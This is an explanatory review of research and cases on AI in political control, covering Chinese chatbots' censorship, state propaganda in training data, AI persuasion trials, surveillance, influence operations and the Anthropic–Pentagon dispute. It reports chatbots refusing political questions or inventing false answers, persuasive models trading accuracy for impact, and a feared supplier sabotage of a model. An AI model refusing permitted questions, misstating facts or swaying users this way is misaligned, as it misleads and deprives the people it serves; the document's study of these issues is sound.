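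Automated censorship may be useful to the state even when it classifies posts poorly. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy: How Automated Censorship Works in China*, found a notable gap between automated and human decisions. They conclude that the system's main strength is profiling users and sorting information on a large scale.

### Whether language models change the result

Language models probably weaken part of Yang's finding. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that such models could be used to build classifiers that recognise dissent from only a few examples. Training text from around the world also includes a lot of uncensored Chinese, so a model trained on it already contains some of what Yang had to add. When a new phrase becomes dangerous, an official could describe it in a sentence and have the model look for it and its paraphrases.

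New code words would still get past a model used for censorship for a while. Chinese rules also require developers to use lawful training data, and a model trained on nothing about a banned subject will be bad at spotting allusions to it. A censor could avoid this problem by keeping an unfiltered model for its own use or downloading a foreign one.

Language models are less helpful with an older problem for rulers, which is finding out what frightened people think. Farrell notes that some autocrats run opinion polls that only officials may read. Repeating Yang's experiment with a current language model, using posts from a crisis that began after the model's training ended, would show how much accuracy censors still lose.

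### Chatbots that refuse to answer

Censorship can also shape what an AI system writes. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events that censors had removed from social media, cases in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist who was arrested.

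| Model, questioned in Chinese | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | about 8% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | about 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | about 8% |
| Five American models (2023 and 2025) | 0–3% | 6–10% |

The Chinese and American models differed greatly in refusals but less consistently in accuracy, where BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range. Some wrong answers disputed the question, and others left out the sensitive part. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

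Chinese models could give such answers because their developers block certain subjects, or because decades of censorship have left little about those subjects in the training data. Pan and Xu made three comparisons to tell these explanations apart:

- They asked the same questions in English. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, refusals should have dropped sharply. They did drop, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.
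- They looked separately at 30 less sensitive topics. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these questions, so they weren't simply worse or more cautious in general.
- They compared release dates. ChatGLM, which refused least, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. But it also has academic origins, which could explain the difference.

The second comparison is weaker evidence of deliberate filtering than it seems, because sensitive topics are also missing from censored text, and skewed training data would produce the same pattern. The form of the answers is better evidence. A model that lacks information tends to guess, and the story about Liu Xiaobo could be such a guess. A stock apology saying that the model can only provide objective information seems more like a response a developer trained it to give. The regulations also make deliberate filtering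 more plausible, because they require a security assessment before release, and 238 services completed the required filing in 2024. Pan and Xu still say that their study doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

Users may not notice that anything is missing. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Foreign companies that build products on Chinese models could pass on such gaps without knowing it.

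### Propaganda in the training data

Chinese regulators have no power over how American companies train their models, so any Chinese influence on those models has to come by another route. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced one such route through the training data. (Eddie Yang was one of the study's two lead researchers.)

Researchers searched a large public collection of web text used to train models for passages matching about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so developers couldn't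 remove most of this material by blocking official websites. Commercial models could also complete 3% to 10% of distinctive state-media phrases from the first ten words, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

The researchers then tested for a causal effect by further training copies of Llama 2, a model that anyone can download, on scripted news, other state-controlled news about the same subjects, or ordinary Chinese web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions about China more favourably than the original nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other texts had smaller effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original answered yes, while a copy with more training on scripted news called China "a democratic country". Since the copies differed only in this further training, the results are good evidence that propaganda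 in the data can shift a model's answers without anyone filtering them.

To look for the same effect in commercial models, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in a single language, without knowing the language of each prompt. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that weren't about China. When an AI judged the answers, the rate was higher for larger models than for smaller ones, at 88% for Claude Opus and 69% for Claude Sonnet. The team also reports replicating the language comparison with the newest models available when the study appeared.

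Differences between models' answers in different languages are weaker evidence than the training experiment, because Chinese writers may be more favourable to their government for reasons other than state media. A comparison of 37 countries partly addresses this problem. In each country, one language dominates and at least 70% of its speakers live there. Where the press was less free, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language than in English, but such countries also differ in other ways. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that 19 models' descriptions of 3,991 political figures varied with both the language of the question and the region the model came from.

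The percentages in the study by Waight and colleagues show how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. A model whose answers were only slightly more favourable to Beijing every time would score 100%. Neither this study nor Pan and Xu's tested whether reading the answers changed people's minds.

### Trials of persuasion

Conversations with AI can change people's minds when the AI is used to persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trials so far, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and were compared with people who had no such conversation. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by an average of 11.8 points, and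 GPT-4.5 by 10.5. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Several of the results bear on what a government could do with such a system:

- **Size:** Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.
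- **Selection:** The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. This raised a small downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A government wouldn't need a leading AI company to get this far.
- **Personal data:** Tailoring arguments to a person's views and background added less than half a point. A state's files hold far more intimate material, which the trials didn't test, but these results give little support to the fear that surveillance data would make propaganda irresistible.
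- **Facts:** Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Appeals to a person's moral values did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the AIs were equally persuasive whether their claims were true or false. Accuracy may have fallen because a model made to produce many claims runs out of true ones. In a country with a free press, a rival can expose the false claims, but a government that controls the press would have less reason to fear exposure.

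Effects in elections were smaller in the United States. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes trials during the American, Canadian and Polish elections of 2024 and 2025, in which a chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, American support shifted by nearly four points on a 100-point scale after about six minutes of conversation, which is still more than television adverts usually achieve. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) points out that the chatbots' facts were less reliable when they argued for right-wing positions.

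In June 2026, a follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people. The researchers paid the human persuaders bonuses for good results and let the debaters choose the issues.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
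| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from volume. Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. It might therefore have less of an advantage in speech, where nobody can skim. The AI also affected behavior as well as opinions, and was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

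### From willing participants to a state campaign

All of these trials took place in democracies, with people who had agreed to take part and were paid to have the conversation. In the election trials, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Few people would choose to spend ten minutes arguing with their government's chatbot. If 2% of adults did, and their opinions moved by ten points, and 40% of that shift lasted a month, average opinion in the country would have shifted by only 0.08 points at the end of the month.

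Unlike the researchers, a state can also repeat its message for years, punish critics and block competing sources. It can do without a campaign if people already get information from a chatbot that gives slanted answers. Hundreds of millions of people could be exposed this way, and they would have no reason to be on guard. But a slanted answer to a question about history is much milder than a conversation designed to persuade, so its effect could be far below ten points. A trial could measure the effect by giving people ordinary chatbot answers with different degrees of slant.

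It would be hard to run such a trial honestly in an autocracy. A Chinese participant who reported more support for the Communist Party after talking to a chatbot might have been persuaded, or might have concluded that someone was checking the answers. (Actual influence campaigns are a separate kind of evidence, because they show what governments attempt but rarely what it achieves.)

### What people do when they are watched

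Surveillance can silence people without persuading them of anything. *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences* describes Xu Xu's 2019 experiment testing this on 539 students at two Chinese universities. Xu, who also worked on the chatbot audit, used paper questionnaires because an online survey about online surveillance might itself have frightened people. The students read about a university that moved students into worse housing and refused a refund. Some then read that the university used student informers to identify protesters, others that it used digital monitoring, and the rest that it didn't know who was protesting.

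| Change after reading about surveillance | Informers | Digital monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in fellow students (0–10) | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university authority (0–10) | −1.4 | no significant change |
| Willingness to join the protest (1–4) | no significant change | −0.28 |
| Expected share of students joining | −18 percentage points | −16 percentage points |

Digital monitoring discouraged protest without doing much damage to goodwill toward the authorities. The protest was an online complaint to the education ministry, which may be why informers discouraged it less than digital monitoring did. Students exposed to digital monitoring became less willing to complain online but no less willing to complain to fellow students. Xu's analysis suggests that surveillance made students less willing to protest mainly because they expected fewer others to join.

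These answers were about an imaginary dispute, so Xu also looked at a real event. In August 2015, explosions in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people, and online surveillance and censorship in China increased tenfold. In a national survey of nearly 11,000 people, those interviewed just after the explosions were less confident about speaking freely and petitioning the government than those interviewed just before, but the two groups had similar trust in other people. The disaster itself could have shaken people's confidence, but people also felt less secure about speaking and petitioning in provinces with greater surveillance capacity, which fits Xu's explanation.

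Digital surveillance can cause resentment. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, surveyed 2,133 mostly young Chinese internet users in 2023. On a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support), average support was about 3.35 for cameras in public places and 3.3 for cameras in residential compounds. It fell to 2.7 for tracking phone locations and 2.2 for analysing messages, searches and purchases. Support for most kinds of phone monitoring was close to or below the midpoint of 2.5.

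Everyone in the study read about the benefits of surveillance, such as catching criminals. Some also read that the state used it to monitor citizens and suppress dissent, and saw examples from state media, including the use of health codes against bank depositors. This information lowered support for location tracking by 0.27 points and for public cameras by 0.12. Chen and Zhan describe their findings as evidence of resistance, but they measured disapproval in an anonymous survey. People who dislike phone monitoring may be the least likely to protest, since the state can read their phones.

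Together, the two studies point to a dilemma for the state. People tolerate surveillance better if they don't know its political purpose, but it deters protest only if they know that the state is watching for it. One way out is to make control seem routine. PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff* summarises an argument by the political scientist Tony Zirui Yang that censoring harmless content as well as political content makes censorship seem normal and reduces the backlash. Another of his studies found that more than half of respondents had reported content online. According to PoliSciData, that study also included an experiment in which people became more supportive of censorship after researchers encouraged them to report simulated posts.

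### Belief, behaviour and silence

| Form of influence | Effect on political beliefs | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| AI censorship of posts | Not tested | Not tested; the experiment measured the software's accuracy |
| Refusals and slant in chatbots | Not tested on readers | Not tested on readers |
| Persuasive conversation with AI | Yes, with about a third or more left after a month | Yes, in donations to a charity |
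| Digital surveillance | Little change in approval of the authorities | Less stated willingness to protest |
| Taking part in censorship | More support for censorship | Not tested |

The best evidence that AI changes beliefs comes from democracies, where no state ran the conversations. The evidence from China is mainly about what people are willing to say and do. Together, these findings don't show that Chinese chatbots are changing their users' beliefs. It seems plausible that state media gets into the training data, that the data slant the answers, and that conversations with AI can persuade people. But nobody has measured the combined effect, which could weaken at each step.

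A ruler may not need to persuade anyone, because silence is enough to prevent most protests. But the students in Xu's experiment held back largely because they expected others to hold back too, and a single large demonstration could change that expectation in an afternoon. Persuasion would protect a ruler better, but more than half of its effect wore off within a month in the trials, so a government would have to keep repeating it.

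## Case reports of AI used for political control

Unlike surveys and trials, which measure what people say they would do, reports on particular governments describe what officials did with AI and what happened to people afterwards. Most of these reports depend on leaked files, companies that sell the equipment, or activists and exiled journalists. Vendors tend to exaggerate what their systems can do, activists look for the worst abuses, and a leak covers only what one insider could copy. The cases are therefore good evidence of how AI-assisted repression works, but not of how common it is.

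### The Xinjiang policing platform

Police in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Carrozza and colleagues describe a network that combines biometric data, phone tracking and AI-driven risk scores. But when Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the platform's mobile app in 2019, many of its flags seemed to come from simple rules. People could be flagged for driving a car registered to someone else or using an unusual amount of electricity. The platform sent names to officers, who questioned the people flagged and decided what to do with them.

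In one week in June 2017, China's predictive policing system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a leaked internal bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them (64%) to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and detained another 706 on criminal charges. China's embassy in London called the leaked documents fabricated, and the government says the camps were vocational schools.

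If the bulletin is genuine, false alarms did little to restrain the police. The calibration dilemma assumes that punishing harmless people hurts the ruler, but in Xinjiang the state was willing to intern members of a minority it already distrusted. It also had the staff to do so. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted nearly 100,000 security jobs advertised in the region in the year to mid-2017. The platform gave this much larger police force more people to detain, the opposite of what the entrenchment argument predicts about police numbers. But the bulletin covers a single week during a mass round-up, so the share detained may have been much lower at other times.

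### Red health codes and social credit

During the pandemic, an app gave each person in China a green, yellow or red code that determined whether they could travel or enter a building. In June 2022, customers of several rural banks in Henan province, who had lost access to their savings, tried to reach the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest and found their codes had turned red. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the episode as proof that officials could use the codes to restrict people's movement for political reasons.

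The evidence is unusually good because Zhengzhou's disciplinary commission investigated. It found that officials had ordered red codes for 1,317 depositors, and it punished five officials. Officials chose the targets themselves, without an algorithm judging who was dangerous, and the software enforced their decision at every station gate. The codes didn't stop the depositors for long, and hundreds demonstrated in Zhengzhou that July. Men in plain clothes beat some of them, and the authorities soon began repaying the smaller accounts.

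China's social credit system depends more on lists than on AI. It has no single national score for every citizen, although Western accounts often describe one. Separate agencies keep records of whether companies and people have followed particular rules, and some towns have tried points schemes with small rewards and penalties. The harshest part for individuals is a court blacklist that stops people who have not complied with a judgment from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets. By the end of 2018, the authorities had blocked about 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets.

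A court blacklist can still serve political control. Liu Hu, a journalist who had accused officials of corruption, lost a defamation case and then found that he couldn't book a flight. A judge's decision put him on the list, so a more accurate algorithm would not have helped him. He lacked the protection of an independent court.

### Cameras that answer written questions

The newest Chinese surveillance cameras use advanced AI. Olcott (2026) examined more than a dozen procurement documents for the Financial Times investigation *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*. Older systems could find a person only if police already had a matching picture. New ones from the manufacturer Hikvision let an officer type "a woman wearing a red hat" and retrieve the footage. They can also send an alert when a crowd forms or someone enters a restricted area.

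Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union explains that earlier video software could detect only the few kinds of object its makers had put in the work to train it on. Models that handle both images and language remove that limit. On the first day of a protest, an officer could ask such a model to find people holding blank sheets of paper, before anyone had collected example images for training.

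The local government tenders are for modest amounts. One in Sichuan sets aside 900,000 yuan for 175 cameras and their software, about $750 per camera. The 12 tenders for which Olcott gives figures had budgets of just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. If each of China's roughly 2,800 districts and counties spent 10 million yuan, the total would be about 28 billion, less than a tenth of the 300 billion that analysts think the first generation of equipment cost. Some local governments have been late paying for the equipment they already have.

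There is much less evidence about results. An industry executive said the upgrade "saves a lot of time" for police in Hangzhou, Hikvision's home city. The public security minister ordered the move towards predictive policing in 2024, after a series of violent street attacks. But spotting a crowd as it forms is detection, not prediction, and Olcott reports no case in which the new software forecast a protest or led to an arrest. Police still decide how to respond to each alert.

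### Iran's dress-code cameras and the January 2026 killings

Iran began using cameras to enforce its rules on women's dress after the protests of 2022. *AI in an iron grip*, an investigation by the exiled Russian outlet The Insider, says that software identifies women with uncovered heads in cars, shops and streets. The state then issues fines and summonses and blocks bank accounts, with no police officer directly involved.

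Police figures collected by Amnesty International suggest that threats were more common than punishment. In two months of 2023, police sent nearly a million text messages warning about unveiled women in cars. They confiscated about 2,000 cars and referred some 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts, or about one referral for every 250 warnings. Many women continued to appear in public without headscarves, as one would expect when a government overstates its ability to watch and punish people and they do not believe it.

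The uprising that peaked in January 2026 spread to all 31 of Iran's provinces, and security forces put it down by shooting demonstrators. Nobody has established how many died. The government reported 3,117 deaths, including members of the security forces. HRANA, an Iranian human rights news agency based in the United States, had confirmed about 7,000 deaths by February and was still checking thousands more. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the toll may have exceeded 30,000, but estimates that high rely largely on anonymous officials and medical staff.

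The government had a motive to undercount, and it shut down the internet during the worst of the killing, which made independent counting harder. Of the three figures, HRANA's is the best supported as a minimum. Even by the official figure, this would be one of the deadliest crackdowns on protest in decades.

During the uprising, a government with dress-code cameras still depended on men willing to fire, which is consistent with the last-mile argument. This isn't evidence that all AI surveillance is useless against a crowd, because these cameras were never designed to stop one.

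### Facial recognition in Russia and Belarus

In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found him within days, and a court fined him 20,000 roubles, about $300 at the time. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights. The police had never admitted to using facial recognition, and the law didn't require them to record it. The judges inferred that they had used it, partly because the government offered no other explanation of how police had found him so fast. Russia had left the court's jurisdiction by the time of the ruling, so the ruling is more useful to people in the 46 countries still under its jurisdiction.

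Moscow's police have since used the technology preemptively. *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* (Bernard, 2026) summarises research by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez on six AI systems in different countries, including Sfera, which recognises faces in the Moscow metro. According to the researchers, police used Sfera to find people who had joined earlier protests and arrest them before the next one. This avoids most of the base-rate problem, because the software only has to look for known faces.

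Russia's more ambitious plans have gone badly. The Insider reports that by May 2026 only about 7% of the country's 15 million cameras were connected to AI, though that is still about a million cameras. The FSB, the domestic security service, commissioned a system called "Spider" that would read the news, identify activists and forecast unrest. The contractor couldn't build it, and duty officers still write the daily summaries themselves. These failures are a reason to doubt the official claims in the same article, such as the chief investigator's claim that AI has identified hundreds of suspects.

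The Insider reports that Belarusian security services have used AI to search photographs and video of marches in 2020 and 2021, and that people went to prison years after taking part. Anyone deciding whether to march therefore has to consider what future software will be able to recognise in the footage, as well as which cameras are working now.

### Surveillance purchases in Africa

Eleven African governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI-powered surveillance, including over $470 million by Nigeria, according to a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network. Bencherif reports these figures in the advocacy essay *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* and says that Chinese companies and banks supplied or financed much of the equipment. Governments justify the purchases as a way to fight crime, but the researchers found little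 evidence that the cameras reduce it.

Bencherif also reports that cameras cluster where opposition parties organise and protests have taken place. This placement may have a political purpose, or it may reflect the concentration of shops, ministries and theft in city centres, where parties and protesters also gather. A better test would compare opposition districts with government strongholds that have similar crime rates.

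The spending measures intent and capacity. Bencherif names no protest that the cameras prevented and no one who was imprisoned because of them, although he argues that their main effect is to make people stay at home. A lack of arrest records would be consistent with that effect, but also with cameras that don't work.

### Influence campaigns and their reach

Governments also use AI to shape opinion, often in other countries. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns whose accounts the company had banned.

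The Russian operation ran a fake research institute in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. It mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators had ChatGPT create fake leaked documents, but that much of what the institute published was original work by its staff. The operators used the chatbot most often for office work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian, Iranian ChatGPT Influence Operations* (2026) notes that they mostly had it write progress reports for their superiors.

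*OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an Iranian campaign invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. The campaign also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention.

OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the highest it has given to a campaign it disrupted, on a scale that runs to six. The scale measures how far a message travels, for example from one website to established media and public figures, not whether it changes anyone's mind. The operators' reports claimed successes, including a response from a member of the European Parliament, but the operators had a reason to impress their bosses. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI checked the claims and found that false stories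 planted in news outlets reached more people than fake social media accounts did.

These campaigns resemble traditional propaganda, with AI doing the clerical work more cheaply. They did not use the long, tailored conversations that changed opinions in the persuasion trials. However, OpenAI can see only how people use its own models, so a careful operator running a downloaded model would not appear in its reports.

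A February 2026 case is closer to domestic control. Someone associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had it edit status reports about covert operations against critics at home and abroad. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded Chinese law enforcement was making a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. The network still needed many people to run it, with The Insider putting its size at hundreds of employees and thousands of fake accounts.

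### From security abroad to policing at home

Equipment and software built for war are often also sold for police work. A former US Air Force officer who had helped develop aircraft that filmed whole Iraqi cities later sold a similar service to Baltimore. In 2020, his planes photographed most of the city every second in daylight so that police could track people and cars to and from crime scenes. Analysts did much of the tracking by hand, which AI could now do. In 2021, after the city had ended the programme, a federal appeals court ruled that it violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches.

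Companies also transfer methods between military and domestic uses. Palantir, which runs the Pentagon's Maven targeting software, also builds software that helps US immigration officers choose and track people to deport. Both jobs involve merging many databases and ranking the people or places in them.

Sania and colleagues studied six systems. Bernard reports that a security crisis influenced the introduction of four of the six, and that four were initially developed by private companies or public-private partnerships. The researchers chose only systems with enough public information, so these proportions may not hold for more secret ones. They also found more technical detail about the Xinjiang platform than about the licence-plate cameras of Flock Safety, an American company whose customers include police, businesses and neighbourhood associations.

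Flock's search records give a rare indication of how often police run searches connected with protests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of about 12 million searches that American police agencies made between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that more than 50 agencies had between them run hundreds of searches connected with protests. That is less than 0.01% of the total, but officers often give a reason as vague as "investigation", so the real share could be higher. The records don't show how many of the protest searches concerned crimes committed at a protest rather than the protest itself.

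American law restricts the government more when it tracks people itself than when it buys information about them. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. Data brokers sell similar information from phone apps. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that it bought such data without warrants and had searched the data on Americans five times in two and a half years. The Posse Comitatus Act, the law against using federal troops as police, doesn't clearly cover buying or searching this data, because nobody is arrested or even approached.

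AI makes this gap more important. There are only five searches because each one takes an analyst's time, but a language model could go through the records of millions of people and write a profile of each.

The European Union's AI Act bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. It also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, so the ban might not apply to a tool as long as officials keep it in that category.

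### Anthropic and the Department of War

A dispute over who should set these limits led to a lawsuit in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, which are mostly undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Their contract terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic couldn't enforce the ban technically or directly see how the military used the model.

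In autumn 2025, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply chain risk if it refused, or to use a wartime production law to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the department formally applied the label in March.

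Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without people. It also said that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. It accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The government argues that officials who answer to voters should decide how the country fights, and that a company shouldn't be able to veto their decisions. The department also worried that Anthropic might change a later version of Claude so that it failed when needed. It cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argued in court that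 a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

The department had used two different laws to label the company, so two courts ruled. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the second ruling.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
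| Law behind the label | A narrower military procurement law | A broader supply chain law from 2018 |
| Outcome | Label unlawful | Label lawful, by two votes to one |
| Is Anthropic a risk? | No real basis for thinking it would sabotage Claude | Yes, because it shapes how each new version works, whatever its motives |
| Free speech | The government punished the company for criticising it | The department excluded it for refusing a contract term |

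The two courts agree more than their outcomes suggest. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the narrower law, and the California judge accepted that the department may choose any supplier it likes. They disagree about the government's motive. The California judge pointed out that the department was still trying to sign a contract with Anthropic just after calling it a danger. The appeals court's majority gave more weight to Anthropic's refusal. Its dissenting judge warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

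The label under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

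Neither ruling shows that the department planned to spy on Americans en masse. The department may have wanted the broader terms on principle, or to avoid negotiating over each new use. Neither court decided which kinds of AI surveillance are legal. Both sides have a point about accountability, since voters can't remove a company's executives but also can't judge surveillance they don't know about. If Congress wrote the limits, they would avoid the private veto the government objects to and would bind every supplier, whereas a contract binds only one, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many others to choose from.
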